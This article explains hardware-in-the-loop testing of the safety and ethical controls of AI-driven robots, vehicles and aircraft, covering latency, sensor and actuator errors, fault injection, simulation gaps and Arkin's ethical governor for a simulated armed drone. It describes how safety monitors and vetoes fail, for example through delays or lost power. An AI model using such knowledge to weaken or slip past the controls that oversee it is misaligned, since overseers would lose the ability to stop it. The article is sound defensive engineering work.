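# Hardware-in-the-loop prototypes for testing the safety and ethical controls of AI systems

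## Verification, validation and the stages of testing

A hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) prototype is a test rig that connects real parts of a machine to a computer simulation of everything else. Engineers have long used such rigs to develop engine controllers, anti-lock brakes and aircraft flight controls, because a simulated car can skid off the road repeatedly without hurting anyone. The rigs can also test the part of a robot, vehicle or aircraft that keeps its artificial intelligence (AI) from doing something harmful or unlawful. HIL testing falls between running the software on an ordinary computer and operating the finished machine in a real room or on a real road.

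### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, while validation checks that the specified system meets the needs of its users and the people it affects. NASA's systems engineering handbook frames these as the questions "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?"

A hospital robot that carries linen along a corridor might have the rule "stay 0.5 m from people". Engineers send it past a dummy two hundred times, and it passes verification because it never comes nearer than 0.5 m. Later, it passes a frail patient with a walking frame at half a metre, and she is startled, steps back and falls. Verification could not have exposed the problem, because it only compares the robot with its specification, and the specification was inadequate. A physiotherapist who had watched such patients walk might have spotted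 it quickly.

In NASA's practice, a verification test traces back to the approved requirements and usually takes place in a controlled setting, where engineers can analyse a failure. A validation test traces back to the "concept of operations", a description of how people will use the system, and requires realistic conditions and typical users. NASA advises doing validation in every phase of development, on models if nothing else exists yet. For example, the robot's developers could have pushed a cardboard box past a few volunteers with walking frames before writing any code.

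*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura et al., 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, illustrates the difference between verification and validation with a restaurant robot that must not crash into people or exceed 0.8 m/s. To verify the robot, testers send the whole machine from the kitchen to a table in a controlled scenario and check it against those requirements. To validate it, they put it in realistic restaurant conditions and ask users or customers to confirm that it suits its purpose. Testers may use the same robot and floor for both, but they judge the robot by a different standard in each.

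Machine learning makes verification less clear-cut. In the rule "Stay 0.5 m from people", "people" is harder to check than the distance, which is a number. A robot usually recognises people with a component trained on examples, and according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), those examples are the component's only specification. Nobody knows how to define, in terms a proof could use, what it means for an image to contain a car. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, and a check of the distance rule is only as reliable as the check of the detector that feeds it.

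### From model to machine

Developers normally move through a series of stages, swapping simulated parts for real ones as they go.

| Stage | What is real | What is simulated | What engineers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Only an ordinary computer | The controller (as a design model), the machine and the world | Whether the idea works at all |
| Software-in-the-loop | The control code | The processor's surroundings, the machine and the world | Whether the code does what the design intended |
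| Processor-in-the-loop | The code and the type of processor that will run it | Sensors, actuators, the machine and the world | Whether the compiled code behaves correctly on that processor |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The controller and its connections, sometimes sensors or actuators | The rest of the machine and the world | Whether the controller works as part of a system, in real time |
| Physical trial | The whole machine and the space around it | Nothing, though dummies may stand in for people | Whether the machine behaves as intended in that space |

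For the hospital robot, the model-in-the-loop stage might involve only a diagram in which a block receives a distance and outputs "go" or "stop". Software-in-the-loop testing replaces the diagram with the program itself. A programmer who has confused metres with centimetres will discover the mistake at this stage, at little expense. Most published work concerns testing in simulation. Chur and colleagues counted 43 papers mainly about simulation-based testing and 13 about real-world testing.

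*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) cites a study in which researchers used a low-fidelity simulation to reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs found during a robot's field test. This is a good argument for simulating first, but a weaker one for relying on simulation alone, because reproducing a known bug is easier than finding it.

At the processor-in-the-loop stage, the code runs on the chip that the product will use, or one like it, while a simulator supplies the inputs. The software company MathWorks, in *Validation and Verification for System Development*, classes this as a check on the compiled code that does not run in real time, so the simulation and the processor can wait for each other between steps. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, also want the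 simulator to carry forward the effects of each of the AI's decisions, so that testers can see where a whole series of decisions leads.

Physical trials vary in how realistic they are. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) separates controlled trials from field trials. In a controlled trial, a drone flies behind nets or on a tether. The guide describes one indoor arena that measures 7 by 7 by 4 metres and has 16 cameras to track the aircraft. In a field trial, the drone encounters wind, obstacles and passers-by. For cars, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists tests that include a dummy pedestrian crossing the lane at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h.

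As tests become more realistic, developers can run fewer of them. Before Hobbs and colleagues flew a neural network on a small satellite, they ran thousands of tests in simple simulations, ten with the processor in the loop and eight with further hardware. The simulations covered far more situations than the eight hardware tests could, but they included no hardware, so neither set could replace the other. Regulators have reached the same conclusion. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, and the proposal for a global technical regulation listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires virtual, test-track and real-world testing together.

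### The loop on a HIL bench

On a HIL bench the hospital robot's controller sits on a table, wired to a computer. There are no wheels and there is no corridor. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The simulation computes where the robot and the patient are at this instant. Say they are 0.70 m apart.
2. An interface converts that distance into the electrical signal or data message that the robot's range sensor would have produced, and sends it to the controller's normal input.
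3. The real controller reads the signal, runs its own software, including the rule about people, and issues a command to the wheel motors: slow down.
4. The interface intercepts the command and passes it to a mathematical model of the motors and wheels.
5. The simulation advances by a small step of time, perhaps a millisecond, and computes the new distance. The loop returns to step 2.

The controller's clock runs at its normal speed, so the simulation must finish each step before the moment it represents passes. Otherwise, the controller will use outdated distances and the test will measure the bench's delay instead of the robot's. Among the in-the-loop methods that MathWorks compares, only HIL runs in hard real time, meaning that a missed deadline counts as a failure. Running in hard real time lets the bench show when a correct decision came too late. At 0.8 m/s, the robot moves another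 8 cm towards the patient during a delay of a tenth of a second.

Some test benches include more of the real hardware. Hobbs and colleagues tested an AI controller for a satellite that had to point a sensor at a target while keeping the sensor at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The AI ran on the spacecraft's processor and sent commands to a duplicate of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove a set of reaction wheels, the flywheels that turn a satellite. An ordinary computer simulated the satellite and the Sun. It used data from the board to calculate how the spacecraft would have moved, then reported the new position to the AI.

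The European Commission distinguishes closed-loop testing, in which the simulated surroundings respond to what the system does, from open-loop testing, in which they do not, as when engineers play back recorded traffic. Suppose engineers play the hospital robot a recording of a patient getting closer. The control orders a stop, but the distance in the recording keeps shrinking as if the robot were still moving. This test can show that the control reacts, but only a closed-loop test can show whether the reaction keeps the patient safe.

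A physical trial, unlike a HIL test, does not require anyone to model the surroundings, so it can expose the system to conditions that programmers did not anticipate, such as a slippery floor or sunlight on the camera. Some tests combine the two approaches. In a "vehicle-in-the-loop" test, a real car drives on a track or test bed while a computer supplies virtual surroundings. Hobbs and colleagues describe laboratories where robot arms reproduce the path of a simulated spacecraft, with one metre of floor representing a thousand metres of space, so that real sensors can be used in the test.

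"Human in the loop" is a different idea from hardware-in-the-loop, but their abbreviations are easily confused. Some engineers shorten "hardware-in-the-loop" to HITL, while Hobbs and colleagues reserve HITL for tests of how people and autonomous systems work together. NASA's handbook likewise uses "human-in-the-loop" for a test that includes representatives of the system's future operators. In debates about AI policy, the phrase usually describes a working system rather than a test, and means that a person must approve a decision before the machine acts on it. Hardware-in-the-loop testing and human involvement can each occur without the other.

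### Where an ethical control sits

An ethical control is a component that checks, blocks or replaces an AI's chosen action according to rules about harm, law or priority, such as a rule for which of two people a rescue robot goes to first. The category overlaps with ordinary safety engineering but is broader, and the 0.5 m rule could belong to either. Luckcuck cites a British standard for robots, BS 8611, under which ethical harm covers anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, so a robot can cause ethical harm by terrifying a patient without touching her.

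Designers can put the control inside the planner, the part of the system that chooses the next action, so that the rule helps shape each choice. In a robot run by a language model, the rule may be written as text. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* describes written "AI constitutions" that developers include in the model's standing instructions. A planner that takes the rule into account from the start can find a route around a patient, where a later check might only stop the robot. However, a bug or malicious instruction that corrupts the planner can also corrupt the rule. Testers also can't examine the control as a separate component, so they have to test it through the behaviour of the whole system.

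A control can instead sit between the planner and the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine). An ethical governor sits there and can veto an action before the machine carries it out. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) credits the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech with the first working ethical reasoning of this kind, a separate module for autonomous weapons. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Arkin's governor evaluates a plan before execution and forbids it if it breaks a prescribed constraint. The idea has since spread to civilian machines. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robot arms that combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with explicit rules.

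A veto is the bluntest action such a component can take. Aerospace engineers use a similar method, run-time assurance, in which a simple trusted monitor takes over from an untrusted controller when the system is about to cross a safety boundary. Hobbs and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover both designs that switch to a backup controller and filters that change a command only as much as safety requires. If the hospital robot's planner orders full speed towards the patient, a veto stops the robot, a switch gives control to a simple program that backs the robot away, and a filter reduces the speed just enough for the robot to keep its distance. All three have clear inputs and outputs, which makes them suitable for bench testing. Engineers can feed them dangerous commands that the planner might produce only once a year.

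The most thorough separation puts the control on its own hardware. Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026) presented an example, the "Asimov Box", at Princeton in *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots*. A language model turns the user's request into commands for the robot, which travel over a one-way link to a second unit. This unit checks the commands against rules and may amend them before they reach the actuators. It never receives the user's prompt, so the prompt cannot influence it directly.

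The position of a control affects which tests are worth running. Software-in-the-loop tests can exercise most of the logic of a rule inside a planner or of a governor, but they don't show whether the governor's veto reaches the motors in time. Separation is the main advantage of putting a control on its own hardware, and a simulation that runs both units as programs on one laptop can't test it. A system can have controls in more than one position. "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end," Hamed Hassani, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Engineering, whose article recommends checks at several stages of a robot's system.

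### What a basic prototype is, and what it leaves out

A basic prototype is the smallest rig that closes the loop around the control: a board running the real control software, a computer simulating the machine and its surroundings, and an interface between them. The board is often a cheap general-purpose one, because the product's electronics do not exist yet. NASA accepts such early versions as test objects alongside finished products, but tests on them support narrower conclusions. MathWorks notes that prototyping on a PC or other stand-in hardware puts less emphasis on efficient code and on input and output delays than prototyping on near-production hardware does. A veto that takes 20 milliseconds on a hobbyist's board may take 5 or 50 on the product. The European Commission's regulation defines HIL more strictly, as involving the final hardware of a vehicle subsystem running the final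 software. Many research prototypes described as hardware-in-the-loop would not meet that definition, though they are useful for checking logic and connections.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing mostly does not apply to AI systems without a body. A chatbot takes in and produces only text, so it has no range sensor to simulate or motor commands to intercept, and testing its refusals on an ordinary server already tests the real system. The exception is a control with a physical part, such as a switch that cuts power to the computers running a model. Engineers can connect that switch to a simulated load and a real trigger signal on a bench, then check whether it opens, how long it takes, and whether any software command can hold it closed.

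## What real hardware adds to a software simulation

A robot's ethical control can contain the right rule and still let the robot hurt someone, because applying the rule depends on other components, from the sensors to the brakes. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys controllers that come with a mathematical proof of safety and lists effects that can degrade that safety on hardware: errors in estimating the machine's state, control frequency and delay, outside disturbances, dynamics that the model leaves out, and actuator limits. A HIL bench can also expose faulty connections between components and show how the system responds when a part breaks. An ordinary simulation tends to hide these problems because, unless programmed otherwise, its sensors report the true distance and its motors deliver whatever force the controller requests.

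### A stopping-distance example

In an illustrative example, a robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s². A person steps out 0.8 m ahead, and the ethical control correctly decides that the robot must stop. The braking distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration, so the robot needs 1.5² / (2 × 3) = 0.375 m. In a simulation where decisions take no time, it stops with more than 40 cm to spare and the control passes the test.

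The real robot keeps moving at full speed until the brakes take hold.

| Part of the chain | Delay | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 50 ms | 0.075 m |
| Ethical check | 300 ms | 0.450 m |
| Data bus | 10 ms | 0.015 m |
| Actuator | 80 ms | 0.120 m |
| Braking | | 0.375 m |
| Total | 440 ms | 1.035 m |

With a total delay t, the stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a). The robot now needs 1.035 m to stop but has only 0.8 m, so it hits the person at about 1.2 m/s. The control made the same correct decision in both cases.

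By the same formula, the robot can stop within 0.8 m if the total delay is at most 283 ms. The sensor, bus and actuator use 140 ms of that, so the ethical check has to finish in about 143 ms. Alternatively, the designers could keep the slow check and limit the robot to 1.2 m/s, so that it stops in 0.77 m. Neither remedy changes the ethical rule, and the designers can't choose sensibly between them until they know the four delays.

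### Latency and missed deadlines

Simulators hide latency mainly because simulated time can stop. If a check takes 300 ms to compute, an ordinary simulator freezes the robot and the person until it finishes. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that searches for the safe action closest to the one the robot's controller requested. In one configuration the filter took more than four times its 50 ms budget, but the simulator paused while it ran, so the robot's task performance did not suffer. On a physical robot, the developers would need to reduce that overhead or use a faster mode that skips the search.

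Hardware tests can also show that a component is fast enough. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes a monitor for robot arms that its developers evaluated on a simulated benchmark. The benchmark had no real-time clock, so it could not show whether the monitor would meet its deadlines on a real arm. The developers then timed it on a physical arm that has to complete an action every 100 ms. The monitor finished its computation within 28 ms in 95% of cases, and none of the 500 measured steps missed its deadline.

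Missing a deadline can severely degrade a controller's performance. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, took a driving model that ranks among the leaders on a standard simulated benchmark and enforced a deadline shorter than the model's latency. The unchanged model collided on 80 to 90% of routes. Much depends on what the vehicle does while it waits for the model's output. A controller that holds its last command accumulates error, while one that keeps following the last plan, correcting it with fresh measurements of the vehicle's motion, can lose much less performance. Designers face the same choice with an ethical control. If the robot carries on with its previous command until a veto arrives, a dangerous action continues during any delay, whereas slowing down during the check gives the veto more time to arrive.

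Average latency is a poor guide to safety because delays grow when the processor is busy. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) examines a small computer whose processor, graphics chip and memory controller share a memory bus. An AI program running on the processor has to share the hardware with the device's other tasks. The paper's acceptance conditions therefore include a 99th-percentile latency that fits within a 100 ms cycle. At ten decisions a second, the slowest 1% still amounts to an average of one decision every ten seconds. A bench test of an ethical control should run it alongside the navigation, logging and camera software that will share the hardware in the finished robot.

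Some engineers also look for the worst-case delay. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes a safety check that its developers timed over 10,000 cycles in three scenarios with people near a robot. The AI stage averaged about 25 ms and varied little. The developers reversed the stopping-distance calculation, using the worst-case time to work out how far the robot should stay from people. A longer delay than any in those 10,000 cycles could still occur, so a cautious designer would add a margin.

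Measured delays can also change the design. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a full decision on the robot's own computer took a median of 590 ms. With that delay, the robot in the stopping example would travel 0.885 m and pass the person before it began to brake. The system keeps this slow planner out of the control loop and checks actions with a separate safety shield that takes 14 ms. With a 14 ms shield instead of the 300 ms check, the example robot would stop in 0.606 m.

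Running the planner on a faster computer nearby cut the median to 165 ms, but 0.4% of decisions then timed out on the network. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) shows why such delays need checking against the physical situation as well as the platform's own limits. A system can meet its general timing requirement and still order braking too late to help. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), warns that a slow guardrail may cause the collisions it is meant to prevent, because it reduces how often the robot can correct its course.

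### Putting the delays into a simulation

A simulation can include delays, and Huang's team ran their deadline experiment this way inside a driving simulator. If a programmer adds 300 ms to the ethical check, the simulated robot will hit the simulated person. But the programmer has to know the length of the delay first, and engineers measure it on the bench.

Huang and colleagues time the whole path from the camera frame to the finished plan, on the computer that will run the model, in its normal operating state, and take the 95th percentile. Timing the AI model alone gives only a lower bound on this latency, which can justify rejecting a model but not accepting one. The full measurement kept the team from choosing a model by its benchmark score. On a full-scale vehicle, it ruled out the two highest-scoring candidates, and neither completed a trip when the team tried them anyway. The model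 they selected passed four trips out of five, though five trips are too few to tell much about its failure rate.

After measuring the delays, engineers can put them into the simulation and run thousands of cases. They should enter a range of delays rather than one average, because real delays vary with load. The simulation will still lack any delay that nobody thought of, such as one caused by a camera driver that stores three frames before passing them on. A bench with the real camera and driver includes that delay automatically. Delays in simulated parts are still assumed, so if the bench has no real motor, the 80 ms for the actuator remains an assumption.

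### Sensors, actuators and interfaces

Suppose the hospital robot, with its 0.5 m rule, has a range sensor that can be wrong by 5 cm. When the sensor reads 0.52 m, the person may be only 0.47 m away. The robot has then broken the rule, but its log records a permitted distance. Dawson and colleagues describe how to derive a stricter safety condition from a known bound on the measurement error. Here the robot would keep a measured distance of at least 0.55 m. This works only if the bound is right, and engineers have to find it by testing the real sensor in the conditions where the robot will work. Sensor noise can also make a control switch rapidly between "stop" and "go" when a person stands close to the limit.

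A sensor may also miss something entirely. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of removing the same number of pixels from a driving model's images. Cropping the edges changed the planned path 2.2 to 5.7 times as much as lowering the resolution of the whole image. The factory camera on their test vehicle failed a check of whether it captured what the models needed, so they had to add another camera. A rule about pedestrians, however well written, cannot protect someone outside the camera's view. A bench that feeds the controller artificial images of the right width would not reveal this problem, so testers need the actual camera or an accurate model of its view.

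Actuators may respond differently from the model even when they receive the correct command. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report a good example from flight. In September 2024 they tested a safety filter on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to try out experimental control software. One test limited the load factor, the g-force on the pilot, to between 0.2 and 4 g. The designers' model described the aircraft's response with the equation

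dN/dt = (u − N)/τ

where N is the actual load factor, u is the commanded one and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly N follows u. Under this equation, N approaches u and never overshoots it. Capping the command at 4 g should therefore have kept the pilot below 4 g.

The pilot pulled hard on the stick, and the filter kept the command within the limits. The measured load factor still exceeded them by fractions of a g, because the real actuators behave in more complicated ways than the equation describes. The team counted all 14 test points as successes, which seems fair for such small overshoots. They suggest adding a margin or using a better actuator model. A similar overshoot could matter more in a robot hand that must not squeeze a patient's arm beyond a set force. Actuators also have physical limits. If worn brakes limited the robot in the stopping example to a deceleration of 1.4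 m/s², it would need slightly more than 0.8 m to stop, even with no delay.

Interface errors occur when each component works but the connection between them does not. *A Framework for Real Time Hardware in the loop Simulation* (Abdalla, Hammad and Yousef, 2014) describes a cheap HIL kit for teaching control engineering. Its interface card had a specified output range of 0 to 5 volts, but the real range was 0 to 4.5 volts. If a designer had chosen to represent "emergency stop" by any signal above 4.8 volts, the ethical control would order the stop every time it should, but the motors would never receive the order. This fault would not exist in a pure software simulation, because the order there is just a variable passed from one function to another.

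The faulty card belonged to the test equipment. A test bench has its own errors, so engineers need to calibrate it before they blame the controller. Abdalla and colleagues corrected the voltage range in software, but they could not remove the card's delay in HIL mode and advised designers to allow for it.

Components can also have mismatched timing. The learned aircraft controller in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) had trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second, but early flight tests supplied data only 10 to 20 times a second. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 15 cm between readings at ten readings a second, compared with 3 cm at fifty. The team also had trouble telling whether the controller or the perception system was causing failed interceptions, so they replaced the real target with a virtual one. The controller could then intercept it,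 which suggested that the perception system was at fault. Mixing real and simulated parts in this way lets a team test one component at a time.

### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a failure and observe how the system responds. Ethical controls need such tests because their logic usually does not check its inputs. If a camera freezes on a picture of an empty corridor, even a correct control will keep giving permission to drive. A memory error could also change "forbid" to "permit" after the check has finished.

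A typical procedure begins with a fault-free run, which *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) calls the "golden run". Its bench includes a real vehicle control unit, the data network that cars use, and a physical steering wheel and pedals. The testers record normal behaviour, repeat the run while altering signals on the network, and compare the two recordings. They don't need to modify the software, so they test the same software that would run in the car.

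In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) run driving software on a small embedded computer connected by a network cable to a simulated road. They can delay or drop camera frames, shift a sensor's apparent position, or flip individual bits inside the processor and graphics chip. For dropped frames, they report how often the car completed each manoeuvre.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
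|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

The cameras deliver ten frames a second, so a 10% loss means about one missing frame each second. With this loss, the car could usually follow another vehicle, but it failed to overtake almost half the time. A rule about giving cyclists enough room might therefore pass a test in slow traffic but fail during overtaking with the same fault. Testers need to try each fault in the situations where the control matters most.

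That creates many combinations, and preparing them by hand is slow. Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write the test scenarios, and estimate that this cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. The generated tests showed the same general pattern as the hand-built ones, but overestimated success at the worst point, with 62% for overtaking at a 10% loss instead of 55%.

A hazard analysis can help testers decide which faults to inject. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) planned a flight test in which a safety monitor would supervise an AI pilot. Under their method, a command can be unsafe because it comes in the wrong situation, never comes, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or too short a time. To test a robot's veto, testers could therefore inject a false alarm, a lost veto, a late veto, and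 a veto that ends before the person has moved away. Their monitor also relies on receiving the AI's intended command on time, so delaying that command would be an obvious test.

Testers then have to decide what counts as a good response. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how often and how quickly a system's fallback routine succeeds after an injected fault, and how fast hardware safety interlocks respond. The most basic fault test for an ethical control is to cut its power and see whether the robot stops or carries on unsupervised. Published prototypes often leave such tests for later. Hobbs and colleagues listed faulty sensors and actuators as a possible extension of their satellite bench, but had not yet tried them.

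### What simulation does better

A HIL bench runs in real time, so testing ten thousand ten-second encounters would occupy one bench for about 28 hours, not counting resets. A software simulation can run faster than real time and on many computers at once. Huang and colleagues completed 1,085 simulated drives and a handful of trips in the real vehicle. If an ethical control has a logic error that appears only when two people approach from opposite sides in poor light, a large simulation is far more likely than a bench to find it.

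A software simulation can stage accidents without hurting anyone. This matters more for ethical controls than for most software, because the hardest cases are often those in which someone gets hurt whatever the machine does. A hardware bench keeps part of this advantage because its people are also simulated, but its real motors can still break or injure an engineer.

Another strength of simulation is that a programmer can replay the same scenario with the ethical rule on and then off, and attribute any difference to the rule. This works only if the simulation gives the same result each time, which it may not. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) deals with simulated tests whose outcomes vary between runs, making failures hard to reproduce. Before comparing two versions of a control, testers should run one version several times to see how much the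 results differ.

### How well simulated results carry over

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a small drone. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network in simulation to fly a 1.2 kg quadcopter, then installed it on the drone's ordinary flight computer, which has only about 50 kilobytes of memory to spare for it. The network takes 15 numbers describing the drone's state and produces a command for each of the four motors. Running the network once took 93.4 microseconds, and the whole control loop took 137.6. New measurements arrive about every 1,540 microseconds (650 times a second), so the hardware test showed that latency was not a problem in this case.

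The drone flew a square path both in simulation and in a room with motion-capture cameras. The real drone's positions and speeds matched the simulation well, but its motor commands differed more. Hegre and colleagues think their estimates of how quickly the motors respond were inaccurate, and recommend measuring the motors and propellers on a test bench. Feedback probably explains why the flight path changed so little. If a motor responds more slowly than expected, the drone drifts slightly, the error appears in the network's next input, and the network commands more thrust.

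It therefore matters which quantity an ethical control depends on. A control that keeps the drone out of a certain area would probably have worked much as it did in simulation. A control that predicts whether the drone can stop before reaching someone relies on the motor model, where the mismatch was larger, so a close match in the flight path alone would give too much confidence in that prediction.

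The US Air Force's Have Remy project tested a more dramatic transfer from simulation to flight. During 2025, students at its Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, a research division of the defence company Lockheed Martin, on AI pilots that could evade missiles. The AI pilots flew the X-62A, which also carried the load-factor filter. According to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), they trained on billions of simulated missions. Engineers varied the simulated conditions in the hope that real conditions would fall within the range, according to the magazine Aerospace America. The best AI pilots moved on to more realistic simulators. In the last of these, the students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air.

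About six live flights followed in autumn 2025, covering more than 100 test points with at least five versions of the AI. The crew took off by hand, selected an AI and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. They took it back once the AI had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. *Burning Down the Miracles*, in the trade publication Autonomy Global, reports that the AI pulled just under 6 g, right at the aircraft's limit, and that engineers updated the software almost overnight between batches of flights. To do so, they recreated the behaviour from the flights in simulation.

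These accounts describe simulators and live flights but no separate HIL stage, although earlier AI work on the same aircraft included one. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), teams in Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, had to progress from software-in-the-loop to hardware-in-the-loop simulation before they could fly.

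Participants said the AI pilots mostly flew as expected, with some surprises. One AI turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. The students had sat through the manoeuvres in a simulator, but it was fixed to the ground and couldn't make them float. Whether a crew can tolerate a manoeuvre is partly a question of validation, and that question only arose properly in flight.

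Lockheed Martin calls the result "robust sim-to-real transfer", but its statement gives no figures for how closely the flights matched the simulations. The missile was also imaginary, and the aircraft received a simulated warning, as Defense One reported in *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). The flights therefore tested the AI's control of a real aircraft, but not whether a real sensor could find a real threat. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a step toward testing this, in which the X-62A tracked a live T-38 jet with an onboard sensor and an AI steered the X-62A into position to intercept. Neither test involved an ethical control. The Aviationist (2026) notes that test pilots fly aboard the X-62A to disengage the AI if necessary, so they were the final safeguard.

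### Measuring the simulation gap

The simulation gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves on real hardware. A single average for that difference can mislead, because a simulation may be accurate when a robot moves slowly and poor when it brakes hard. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, therefore treat the gap as a function of two things. The state x describes the machine at a given moment, for example its position and speed. The input u is the command it receives. If f(x, u) is the next state according to a simple model and f̂(x, u) is the next state of the more realistic system, then the gap function γ must satisfy

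|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

for every state and input in the range of interest.

The robot from the stopping example shows why both x and u matter. Suppose the simple model leaves out the 80 ms actuator delay. If the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and is commanded to brake at 3 m/s², the model predicts a speed of 1.20 m/s after 100 ms. The real robot has been braking for only 20 ms by then and is still moving at 1.44 m/s, a gap of 0.24 m/s. With a gentler command of 0.5 m/s², the gap is only 0.04 m/s. The error grows with the commanded braking, so the simulation is least accurate in emergency stops, which are what the ethical control is for.

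Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate the function in four steps:

1. Choose sample states and inputs, spaced so that every possible state and input lies close to a sample.
2. Start both systems from each combination, run them for one time step, and record the difference.
3. Train a neural network to give a value at least as large as every recorded difference, while keeping its largest value as small as possible.
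4. Add a margin for the points between the samples, based on limits to how quickly the difference and the network's output can change.

The fourth step turns a fit to the data into a guarantee for untested points, provided those limits are correct. A control can then treat the model's prediction as a range, f(x, u) ± γ(x, u), and approve an action only if every state in the range is safe. The robot can move freely where the simulation is accurate, because the range is narrow, but the control has to be more cautious where the simulation is poor.

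The guarantee can be loose. In one example, a wheeled robot moved around a 3-by-3 area in 0.3-second steps. The network's bound on the gap at the sampled points was 0.11 along one axis and 0.08 along the other. The published constants imply an extra margin of roughly 0.2, which brings the total on the first axis to about 0.3, as far as the robot can travel along that axis in one step. A control using this bound would often stop the robot unnecessarily. Finer sampling would shrink the margin, but collecting the data and fitting the function already took about a day and a half.

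The "realistic" system in that example was also a simulator, a detailed one called Gazebo, so the result measures the gap between two models. Engineers could apply the same definition to a HIL bench by replacing the detailed simulator with measurements from real parts. They would have to choose which combinations to measure, because a million at 0.3 seconds each would take three and a half days, even with no time to reset the bench, and would wear out real brakes. It would make sense to take most of the measurements at high speeds, under hard braking and close to the limits that the ethical control enforces.

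## Military ethical controls tested in software

Researchers have designed some ethical controls in great detail without connecting them to a physical vehicle. In 2009, Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at Georgia Tech gave a simulated armed drone an ethical governor that could veto its attacks. The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), a US Navy university in California, has tried to catch unethical orders before an unmanned vehicle sets out. Both teams tested their rules on ordinary computers and had to assume information that a real vehicle would need to get from its sensors.

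### Arkin's ethical governor

The name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines running at a safe speed. When the drone's controller proposes an attack, Arkin's governor handles it in these steps:

1. An evidence generator takes the proposal, the drone's perception data and the mission's boundaries, and turns them into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks).
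2. An interpreter loads the active rules. Some come from the laws of war and others from the rules of engagement for that mission.
3. The interpreter checks the prohibitions. If any of them applies, the governor blocks the attack.
4. It then checks the obligations. If none of them applies, the governor also blocks the attack.
5. If the attack passes both checks, another component looks for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm to civilians and buildings within a limit. If it finds none, the governor blocks the attack.

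After a veto, the drone resumes its mission, and the governor reports which rule caused the veto. The evidence is recalculated every time the controller proposes an action.

Each rule includes a logical formula. The one that protects cultural property is

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means the drone has identified the target with enough certainty. If both statements are true, the prohibition applies. The obligations in step 4 make the governor stricter than a list of prohibitions, because even a lawful attack can't go ahead unless a rule of engagement requires it.

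The limit on collateral damage in step 5 depends on the target's military necessity, scored from 1 to 5. The governor permits no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. Arkin's team invented these limits and the figures for each weapon's effects for the demonstration.

### The cemetery and the convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. They set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor had to handle many bad proposals. They described two scenarios in detail.

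In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery was inside a kill zone, so the rule about mission boundaries did not protect it. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, applied the prohibition on attacking such sites and blocked the attack.

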